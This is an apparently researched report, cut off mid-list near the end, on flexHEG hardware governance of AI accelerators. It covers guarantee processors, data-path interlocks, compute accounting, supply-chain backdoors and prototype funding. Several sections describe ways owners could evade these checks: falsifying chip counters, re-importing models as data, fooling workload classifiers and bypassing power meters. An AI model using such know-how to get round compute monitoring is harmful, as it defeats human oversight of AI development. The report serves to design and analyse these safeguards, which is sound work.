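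Whichever boundary they choose, governments would need rules for repairs. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance procedures that an owner can't use as cover for tampering. For a sealed tray, an inspector could watch technicians open it, check the new parts and apply a fresh seal. With 100,000 accelerators in trays of eight and the same hypothetical failure rate, there would be about 5,000 failures a year, or roughly 14 a day.

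## The flexHEG design: a guarantee processor on the data path

In the flexHEG proposal, the enclosure holds an accelerator and a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator's work and checks it against a set of rules. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple want the whole design to be open source, so that governments that don't trust each other can all inspect it. IFP, a Washington think tank, includes two more parts in its summary of the design: a secure way to update the guarantee processor's firmware, and an interlock, a component that traffic on the accelerator's data path has to pass through. The full system is still a proposal, and in April 2026 Ansari categorized it as "requires R&D", along with embedded off-switches.

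### What "flexible" adds

A fixed licence or location check doesn't help if governments later want to know something else. A guarantee processor runs general-purpose code, so the approvers could add a new check to chips already in use.

Petrie and colleagues describe several uses that go well beyond checking a licence. A guarantee processor could certify that a particular model had taken a safety test, without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. It could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, and only with specified safeguards in place. It could also support "compute accounting", in which a developer adds up signed records of every job in a data centre to show that they account for its entire capacity, leaving none for a secret training run.

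The design also lets different parties set the rules. In the mildest version, the chips only produce evidence, and the owner decides whether to share it. In the strictest, a group of governments sets the rules and the chips block forbidden work. Between these is a binding commitment, in which the owner chooses a rule and then can't remove it for a fixed period. Two rival states could make matching commitments without giving anyone else power over their chips. If each made a 12-month commitment and promised to renew it six months before it expired, a missed renewal would give the other side six months' warning.

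In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, who often goes by Davidad, sets a target of updating the rules about every 10 minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Nobody could review new firmware in that time, so the target is more realistic for changing a number, such as the maximum cluster size, within a range the approvers have already agreed on.

### The design goals

Petrie and Aarne set out 25 requirements. The guarantee processor needs access to the accelerator's data, an accurate clock and a way to stop the accelerator. It must communicate securely with other guarantee processors, and independent inspectors must be able to confirm that it works as published. Many of the other requirements protect the owner from slow connections, overheating, false alarms and extra work for engineers. Their rough guess is that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases,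 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support.

FlexHEG was also meant to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. The design still needed basic research in April 2026, so that date is no longer realistic.

### Four ways to build it

| Route | Security | Access to data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
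| Software on the server's CPUs | Weakest, because the developer can run other software instead | Code and data that the developer loads through it | Fastest |
| Firmware on existing chips | Better, because secure boot rejects unsigned code, but fault injection may defeat it | Potentially very wide, because some control processors can reach all of the GPU's memory | Fast if the manufacturer helps |
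| Retrofitted hardware | Depends on the enclosure, because an attacker could disconnect the added part | Network traffic or power use, and possibly memory | Slower, but possible for chips already sold |
| Integrated hardware | Strongest, because signals stay inside the chip or on its board | Widest | Slowest |

In the earlier estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the guarantee processor to their designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. They think outsiders could deploy a retrofitted or firmware version in two to four years if it worked smoothly with current hardware. They estimate this would cost $10 million to $100 million. IFP suggests a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a mature prototype, leaving production to industry.

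Software and firmware could also work together. Software inside a trusted execution environment would record what the developer ran, and a regulator would renew the chips' firmware licences only if the records were in order. This is probably the quickest way to get any enforcement, but it would have the weaknesses of both parts, including the cheap attacks on server memory that researchers demonstrated in 2025.

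### Why put an interlock on the data path?

A monitor plugged in beside an accelerator depends on other components for its readings, and the owner might tamper with those components. An interlock on the only route in and out of the accelerator avoids much of this problem, because it lets the guarantee processor record or block every transfer, whatever firmware the accelerator is running.

Designers therefore wouldn't need to know how the accelerator works inside, and they could more easily adapt the interlock from an Nvidia chip to a Google or AMD one. The data path is also the best place to find out what a group of chips is doing. A chip training a small part of a huge model performs much the same matrix multiplications as a chip working alone, but it exchanges far more data with other chips.

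An interlock can't measure what happens inside a chip. It can record that the chip received 10 gigabytes and sent out 2, but not how much arithmetic the chip did in between. The guarantee processor needs another source of data for that, such as performance counters or power readings.

An interlock closer to the arithmetic circuits would reveal more about the computation but would have to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and 900 with other GPUs over NVLink. Its PCIe connection, which leads to the CPU and the wider network, carries 128. Engineers would also have to upgrade the interlock whenever these connections got faster, whereas a passive power meter could stay the same for longer.

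### The network card as a retrofit point

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part for outsiders to modify is the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they can carry up to 100 gigabytes a second. Data centres can also replace them, as Amazon is doing by fitting its own NICs to its NVL72 racks. Amazon's already deployed Nitro system uses NICs to keep customers' virtual machines separate. Nitro is a useful engineering precedent, though it doesn't have to withstand attacks by Amazon itself.

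A NIC is not on every data path, though. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink without using the NICs. An interlock at the NIC would have to treat the entire rack as one black box, with an enclosure around it. The rack also has a separate network for storage and the internet, and another for remote management. If the interlock covered only the network between accelerators, an owner could send a model's weights out through one of the others.

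The NIC might be able to read the accelerators' memory directly, which would reveal some of what happens inside the rack. But the data would pass through several components on the way, and a skilled attacker might falsify it. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

The server's management module would be easier to swap because training speed doesn't depend on it. It can already read power use, but it isn't on the main data path, so its readings would be easier to fake.

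### Encrypted cluster formation

If the interlock encrypts everything it sends, the guarantee processors can control which chips work together. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using a unique identity number for each chip.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the chips it will send data to.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table or requests them from an outside authority. The authority can refuse, or limit the connection's speed and duration.
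4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the authority approved the connection.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

An undeclared chip could still be plugged into the network, but it couldn't read anything without a session key. This could enforce RAND's "fixed set", and an operator could still replace a broken chip by submitting a new plan. If an outside authority supplies the keys, it also learns the layout of every cluster before work starts. The local table is more private and would suit an air-gapped site.

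Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A cluster of 100,000 chips then needs 100,000 session keys, instead of the roughly five billion it would need if every pair had its own. But an attacker who breaks into one chip gets the session keys of every chip that sends data to it, and can read or forge messages from all of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their recent messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

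Some data, such as answers to users, also has to leave the encrypted system. An owner could use this channel to link two clusters that are supposed to be separate, so the rules would need to limit its speed. A 2-terabyte set of weights would take 33 minutes to transfer at one gigabyte a second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits a second.

### How much work is the encryption?

Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. The encryption takes 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they round to 50 operations in total. Detecting changes adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations an H100 can perform each second:

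share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 GB/s | About 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | About 11% |
| PCIe, to the CPU and wider network | 128 GB/s | About 0.5% |

The paper's formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but its answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

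If these percentages translated directly into cost, NVLink encryption would fit within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think buyers would accept under regulation, but memory encryption would not. This is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure, where it doesn't need encryption.

The percentages are only a rough guide to the circuitry and energy required. An H100 reaches its top speed on matrix multiplication, not on AES, so a practical design would use dedicated encryption circuits. The percentages also don't predict how much the chip would slow down. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200s, encrypting the traffic between GPUs slowed training by at least 10%. Ansari notes that nobody has established how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor, and only tests on a working interlock could establish this.

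Authenticating only some of the traffic would use fewer resources. The sender would attach a signature to every block of data, but only a random few would be real, and the recipient would check a random selection of those. Suppose one block in 100 has a real signature and the recipient checks a tenth of the real ones. An attacker who altered a single block would almost certainly go undetected, but one who altered 3,000 would have a 95% chance of being caught. The data would remain readable, so this method wouldn't keep model weights secret. Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate the most important messages, such as those that report how much computing the chips have done.

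### Counting operations across many chips

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capabilities, and some laws set thresholds based on it. A developer could try to stay under a threshold by claiming that one large training run was several unrelated ones. To prevent this, the interlocks could attach a record of past work to all the data that chips exchange.

A single running total doesn't work. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, labelled with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations. The error grows with every exchange. If the chips kept passing the result back and forth without doing any more work, the total would reach 233,000 after ten messages in all.

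Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

1. Each chip is switched off long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, its interlock creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. The interlock adds to this count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock sends its whole log first.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

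In the example, chip B would return a log showing 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's entry and gets the correct total of 3,000.

Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips would take about 28 megabytes, or roughly 30 in Petrie and Aarne's estimate. They consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but the overhead depends on how often the chips send messages. At 1,000 messages a second, the logs alone would use 30 gigabytes a second, nearly a third of the capacity of a fast NIC. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a group. With one entry per 72-chip rack, the log would shrink to about 0.4 megabytes.

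Timing is also a problem because a chip can keep working after its interlock has sent the log but before the data transfer finishes. The interlock could add an allowance for this extra work in advance and halt the transfer if the chip exceeded that allowance.

### Where the count can go wrong

The log covers only work done on flexHEG chips. If a developer trains a model up to the limit, exports it and brings it back disguised as new training data, the count starts again from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect incoming data and publish its hash, which the interlock would recognise. The auditors would have to establish, perhaps from samples, that people had produced the data, which will be difficult now that AI generates so much text.

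The alternative is to delay outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs and would wait 27 months in total between them. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits rather than nine and get 30 months.) A delay of a few seconds might be enough to discourage linking two runs in parallel, because chips training together exchange data constantly. But a chatbot can't wait three months to receive a user's question, so the rules would have to let in small amounts of unexplained data and record the total.

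The method can also miss work on flexHEG chips. If 100 chips each try to solve a problem and only one sends on its answer, the log that travels with the answer doesn't include the work of the other 99. The method could therefore seriously undercount the work done in training that generates many attempts and keeps the best.

The count on each chip is a more basic weakness. The interlock can protect the log from changes in transit, but if an owner makes every chip's counter record half the true figure, the total will also be half and the signatures will still be valid. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

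The guarantee processor could compare the counters with power readings, or assume that a chip worked at its top speed whenever it was on. That assumption would be hard to cheat but unfair to honest developers, because a training run that reached 40% of top speed would appear to have used two and a half times as much computing as it did.

### Recognising a forbidden workload

Some rules depend on what the chips are doing, such as training a model or running one. The simplest check is to give auditors detailed logs and occasional copies of the chips' memory, but these could reveal the developer's secrets. An automatic classifier could examine the same information on site and report only its conclusion. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers trying to fool them.

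An attacker with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping usage logs and running improved classifiers on them later. This might deter a covert adversary, which would have to worry about later detection, but not an overt one.

They would focus long-term research on a stricter method, in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor checks a random sample by repeating the calculations. They would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to check the work of one of the GPU's 192 main processing units. If it could check one result in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 results would have a 99.5% chance of being caught. However, the guarantee processor would need trustworthy copies of the data, which a NIC may not be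 able to get.

The declarations would also produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs about ten operations a second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe, which comes to one gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. Ten looks far too low, because an H100 can multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in a few milliseconds, so the real number could easily be in the hundreds. The guarantee processors would have to divide up the analysis and share only summaries.

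Even a perfect record of the calculations wouldn't show what they were for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws. The chip can't detect whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Monitoring the data centre's cables instead

Rival governments would all have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the governments can't agree on one, two blocs could each build their own, and the system would lock whenever the two processors' results differed. This might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the results.

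*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding a shared processor. The device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passed through and send only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters, which copy light without computing, would let the developer confirm that nothing else was leaving. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the original data, and a secure facility would rerun the work to see if it matched. Checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96% chance of catching a developer who had falsified one record in 1,000.

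The proposal needs no changes to the accelerators, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The developer would have to store all the traffic, and inspectors would have to make sure there were no hidden cables. The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it couldn't directly detect the run itself.

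For a treaty that needs only verification, this looks easier to achieve than flexHEG. But a state that left the treaty could unplug the device and keep using its chips, whereas flexHEG is meant to keep enforcing the rules after the inspectors have gone.

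## Hidden flaws, backdoors and sabotage

Rival governments could rely on a guarantee processor only if they were confident that none of them had planted a flaw in it. That confidence would be hard to establish, because the few countries able to design or manufacture advanced chips are also the ones a treaty would most need to bind. States have supplied rigged security hardware before. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and weakened many of the machines so they could read the messages.

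A planted flaw can be more useful to a state than a laboratory method for opening chips, because it can be built into every chip in a production run at almost no cost per chip. Some flaws would let a state ignore the rules on its own accelerators. Others would be backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to spy on another country's accelerators or switch them off. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for flexHEG include having neither kind of flaw.

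### From design to installation

| Stage | What someone could alter | Check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The logic, or a number that is secretly weak | Open review, with a written reason for each choice |
| Software tools | The layout that the tools produce from the designers' code | Comparison of layout and code with an independent tool |
| Foundry | The circuits on all or some of the chips | Imaging of randomly chosen chips; tests by a separate organisation |
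| Packaging | An extra or substituted die | X-rays and dismantling of sample packages |
| Shipping | The device itself, or parts around it | Tamper-evident packaging; a challenge to the chip's registered key on arrival |
| Installation | Wiring that bypasses the guarantee processor | Inspection of the server; a trial job that the rules should block |

Publishing a design doesn't always settle whether it contains a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention two public American encryption standards in which people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of hiding weaknesses. In the 1970s, the agency influenced some tables of numbers in the cipher DES and didn't explain them. Outsiders didn't establish until the early 1990s that the tables made the cipher stronger. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG also had unexplained constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret that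 made its output predictable.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the hardware together and justify every choice, so that any odd choice stands out. They think the enclosure may need this most, because physical defences are much harder to prove correct than logic. For the guarantee processor, states could more easily adapt an existing design and check it afterwards. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each wants a barrier that the other can't open. This swap wouldn't work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

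Designers write a chip's logic as code, and software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. If someone corrupted that software, it could add circuitry that isn't in the published code. A program from another supplier that compares the layout with the code should find the addition, unless someone has corrupted that program too.

Someone could also swap or alter a good chip later in the supply chain. NSA documents published in 2014 describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and modifying it. To detect a swap, inspectors could record each chip's public key at the factory and test on arrival whether the chip holds the matching private key. That works only if nobody copied the private key during manufacture, and imaging the chip can't reveal whether someone did. Even if the key is secure, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure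 TEEs* notes that this doesn't prove the rest of the chip matches its design.

A state could also divert accelerators before anyone fits the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is harder if both are on the same die, because the factory makes them together. Retrofitted parts need extra security between the factory and the data centre.

### Scanning a sample of chips

A foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, could change a circuit after the design has passed every review. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware trojan. Ordinary tests may miss it because it can stay inactive until it receives a rare signal.

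The most direct check is to take a finished chip apart. A laboratory strips off one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with the published layout. This is expensive and destroys the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that inspectors who rely on electron microscopes may miss some alterations, though more expensive imaging and other tests may help. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are still at an early stage.

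Dismantling chips is expensive, so inspectors can do it to only a sample. A sample is enough to detect a flaw that is in every chip, since one good examination could find it. But a foundry could alter only part of a batch, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that finding a few clean chips then doesn't show that the rest are clean.

Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000. If a production run contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

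1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

They describe this as the chance of catching the attacker, but inspectors also have to recognise the flaw. If their tests find it only half the time, the chance falls to 39%. Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If that were one in ten, the chance that a laboratory would image at least one compromised device would be only about 10%. A thief who needed ten bad chips to steal a model would have a 99% chance of keeping them all out of the sample.

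Random delivery would make it less useful to compromise only part of a production run. Suppose 1,000 devices in a run of one million are compromised. A state that bought 100,000 devices, selected at random, would expect to get only 100 of the compromised ones. Aarne and Petrie would also lock manufacturing equipment to the approved design, post observers from each bloc in the factories, and send chips to randomly chosen testing sites. They think even an imperfect version of these measures would make production a harder target than other parts of the system.

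They are probably right about the foundry, provided its owner lets the observers in. Ansari also worries about flaws introduced at the design stage, but observers can't find those by comparing chips with the approved design. A design flaw is also easier to pass off as an honest mistake.

An older manufacturing process would make inspection easier. *Research Directions* lists openly documented processes of 90 to 180 nanometres, much coarser than those used for AI chips. A processor made this way could hold keys and check licences, but it would be far too slow for the rechecking of calculations that Petrie and Aarne want.

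### Circuits chosen after manufacture

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic can be set after manufacture. It contains a grid of similar blocks, and a configuration file determines what each block does and how they connect. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on an FPGA. All sides could audit the configuration file, and the regular grid might make an added circuit easier to spot.

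The foundry also wouldn't know which blocks would later run the licence check. The approvers could exploit this by giving each chip a different arrangement with the same function. If a planted flaw covered 1% of the grid and each chip ran its licence check in a small, randomly chosen spot, the flaw would overlap the check on only about 1% of chips.

Some circuits on an FPGA are fixed, including those that load the configuration file, and a flaw in these circuits could undermine everything else. An attacker who can load a different file can replace the entire guarantee processor, so the file needs the same signature checks as firmware. FPGAs are also slower and bulkier than purpose-built circuits, so they are better suited to checking licences than to encrypting all of an accelerator's traffic.

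### Three processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. With three processors, the chip would follow any two that agreed. A single processor that wrongly approved a forbidden job would be outvoted, but the check would fail if two had the same flaw.

| Arrangement | Bad processors needed to allow forbidden work | To stop lawful work | To leak a secret they all hold |
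|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two votes out of three | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If three processors each have an independent 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least two are flawed is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A further 5% chance that all three share a flaw, perhaps because their makers used the same design tool, raises the total to nearly 8%. Most of that total comes from the shared flaw.

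Firmware is the most obvious component the processors might share. If the approved firmware contains a backdoor, three flawless processors will all run it and their results will match. Independent teams could write three versions from one specification, but they would have to fix and update all three, and a mistake in the specification would affect every version.

Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may make it easier for a single bad one to sabotage the accelerator. This is clearly true when there are two processors and they must agree. When three processors vote, one bad processor can still stop the accelerator if any disagreement halts it until someone investigates. The circuit that counts the votes is another single point of failure, though it can be small enough to inspect thoroughly.

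Voting can't check random numbers either, because three honest processors would each produce a different one. The chip could instead combine all three numbers, and the result would be unpredictable as long as one processor was honest and the others had to commit to their numbers before they had access to its number.

### The danger to lawful owners

Even if nobody plants a flaw, a governance mechanism gives attackers another target. Someone who took over a guarantee processor might stop the accelerator, copy the model in its memory or sign false reports that the owner had broken a treaty. If the enclosure was built to self-destruct, the attacker might be able to trigger it remotely. Ruining 100,000 accelerators this way would do permanent damage, whereas an owner can recover from a withheld licence. The destructive circuit should therefore respond only to its own sensors and ignore commands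 from firmware.

Owners already depend on Nvidia to sign the firmware on its GPUs. But they can refuse an update, and they don't need anyone's permission to keep using their GPUs. Enforced updates and licences would remove both protections.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls, and to submit supporting documents. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) includes a translation of the regulator's statement. The statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It didn't cite any test of an H20.

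American proposals for future chips helped to raise suspicions about Nvidia's existing H20. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control, Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. By 12 August, the authorities had still urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

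Nvidia argued that month in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so the harm could spread well beyond AI companies. Nvidia accepts monitoring software and remote functions that are optional and under the user's control.

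Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, but the best-known one let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Clipper is therefore a better warning about owners who escape controls than about outsiders who hijack them. Juniper Networks is a stronger example for Nvidia's argument. In 2015, Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. An intruder had replaced one of the generator's constants and could use the change to decrypt customers' traffic.

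Nvidia also treats secret backdoors and openly declared controls as much the same thing. Its objection to controls that act without users' knowledge applies only to secret backdoors, but its warning about single points of failure applies to both, since a stolen key or a flaw in a published licence check could still affect every chip.

The US government has taken a similar position on its own military systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also bars outsiders from materially modifying such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't mention on-chip governance, but it counts chips and accelerators as part of the AI technology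 stack, and a system can't run if its accelerators stop.

Shared international control would be hard to reconcile with this policy. If licences needed five of seven governments' approval, any three could stop American military accelerators by refusing. The United States would need an exemption or a veto over shutdowns, and other governments would have the same reason to ask for one.

### Openness, shared control and report-only chips

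FlexHEG's designers respond to these worries with open designs, approval by several parties, and versions that only report. An open design makes a backdoor harder to hide, and buyers can have their own experts examine the design. It would do less to reassure China's regulator, which was worried about tracking and remote shutdown, because if a chip had those functions, publishing its design would confirm them.

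Multi-party approval stops any one government from forcing a malicious update on everyone else, but the protection depends on how independent the approvers are. Under a five-of-seven rule, five allies could approve firmware that spied on the other two. There is little practical experience with multi-party approval. Ansari rates a related idea, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start, as "speculative". It has no prototype, and its proponents haven't settled who should sign or what happens if a signer doesn't respond.

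Report-only designs, which let owners withhold the evidence, go furthest towards meeting the objection. A flaw could still expose data or produce false reports, and a military site might not want to reveal its location. But nobody could use the mechanism to shut down a hospital's or an army's computers, so these designs would also be easier to reconcile with NSPM-11.

This holds only if the hardware has no way to block work. An interlock on the data path can stop traffic, so a firmware update could turn a report-only version into an off-switch. A safer design would give the guarantee processor a copy of the traffic but no control over the original. Governments would then need another way to respond when an owner stopped reporting, such as refusing to sell it more chips.

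## How far the prototypes got

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which helps a group of donors decide on grants, offered to pay for flexHEG prototypes. In its call for proposals, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the fund expected most components to start at level 2 to 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and wanted them to reach 6 or 7. Applicants would have 12 months to turn a concept or a laboratory test into a prototype that worked in realistic conditions. The fund planned to award the grants by the end of 2024, so results were due around the end of 2025.

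The call's security goal was more modest than the August 2024 memo's, which was to leave no technically viable way around the checks. The fund accepted that a state might succeed with a physical attack, as long as attacking tens of thousands of chips cost too much to be attractive.

### Who got the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants worth $4.1 million. About $2.7 million was to come from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

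| Recipient | Recommended grant | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | General support |
| Earendil | $778,000 | Security Layers Project |
| Earendil | $564,000 | Standards Infrastructure Project |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | General support |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | General support |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | General support |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | General support |
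| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | General support |

Earendil was the largest recipient, with two grants totaling $1,342,000. Together, Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec accounted for about three-quarters of the money. The table lists recommended grants, and the fund warned that some might fall through. The table doesn't show which flexHEG component each recipient was supposed to build.

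By default, recipients had to release their work as open source. The fund made an exception for parts such as tamper-evidence components, because publishing a design might help attackers defeat it. A company that builds enclosures may therefore have made more progress than it has published.

The round was small compared with the $10 million to $100 million that Petrie and Aarne's roadmap assumes for the whole system.

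### Other funders

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, commissioned the three-part 2025 flexHEG report, which includes Petrie and Aarne's technical volume. ARIA's funding for the report paid for analysis rather than hardware.

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered between $2 million and $10 million in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. It wanted prototypes of location checks, offline licences and limits on how fast data can leave a server, along with enclosures that could be fitted to leading Nvidia GPUs. It was also considering seed funding a dedicated organisation to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years.

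Unlike the original flexHEG vision, Longview would concentrate on deterring covert adversaries, because it thinks overt ones probably can't be prevented from tampering successfully. SFF's call asked for a device that would disable itself if someone tried to bypass its checks, which is what a treaty needs if a member might openly leave it. A prototype could therefore satisfy Longview and still be inadequate for such a treaty.

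*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by IFP, calls for public money instead, through either a programme like those run by the American defence research agency DARPA or a focused research organisation.

### Enclosures and self-destruction

According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, TamperSec is developing physical defences that can be added to existing high-performance servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that would destroy itself instantly if someone tampered with it. The article found little public information about how secure either company's technology is.

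The BSides Las Vegas talk on destroying GPUs with explosives reported mixed results from eight tests. The target was an Nvidia P100, a model from 2016. The tests covered only the destructive part of the system. In a finished product, a sensor would have to detect the break-in and set off the charge before the attacker could disconnect it, and the talk leaves that integration to future work.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* concludes that flexHEG progress has stalled and that no flexHEG projects are active. It attributes this to companies' weak incentives to adopt the technology and the high cost of developing it. Work on the complete system may have stalled, but the article also describes continuing work at two companies from the flexHEG round, and researchers at two of the funded universities published results in February 2026.

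### The power-measurement prototype

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use, but report no test results. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration in November 2024 of an early flexHEG prototype, which may have been the same device. The article dates SFF's grants to the same month, so the grants probably didn't pay for the prototype.

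The prototype measures an accelerator from the outside, which makes it easier to add to chips already in use. An owner also can't easily falsify the readings without altering the hardware. The owner might still be able to supply the chip with extra power through a wire that bypasses the meter, so the meter and the power cables need a secure enclosure.

Power readings are good evidence against a claim that a chip was idle. An H100 can draw 700 watts when busy but uses far less when idle, so an owner would struggle to pass off a month of heavy use as idle time.

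Estimating operation counts from power use alone is much less reliable. An H100 can perform about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so of two jobs with similar power use, one could perform about twice as many operations as the other. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a comparable experiment on a small Nvidia computer. Its method combines power readings with live data on how busy the chip is. If a governance device got those data from the accelerator's own firmware, a hostile owner might be able to falsify them.

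A power meter can also leak information about a model's weights. The LessWrong post cites research by Chaudhuri and colleagues, who extracted such information during training using heat and power measurements and assumptions about the model's architecture. A governance device would need to analyse detailed readings inside the enclosure and release only the conclusion, though the readings still wouldn't identify the model.

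### Timing a GPU's answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to detect hidden work without trusting the GPU or its server. The four researchers are from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which shared one of SFF's grants. The paper cites the flexHEG reports but doesn't name a funder, so it is unclear whether that grant supported the work.

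In their method, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is secretly running a model, the puzzle has to compete for the same circuits or memory, and the answer arrives late. The researchers tried four kinds of puzzle:

1. In the hash search, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target number. The hash function needs a lot of memory, which makes the search harder to hand over to a cheaper chip.
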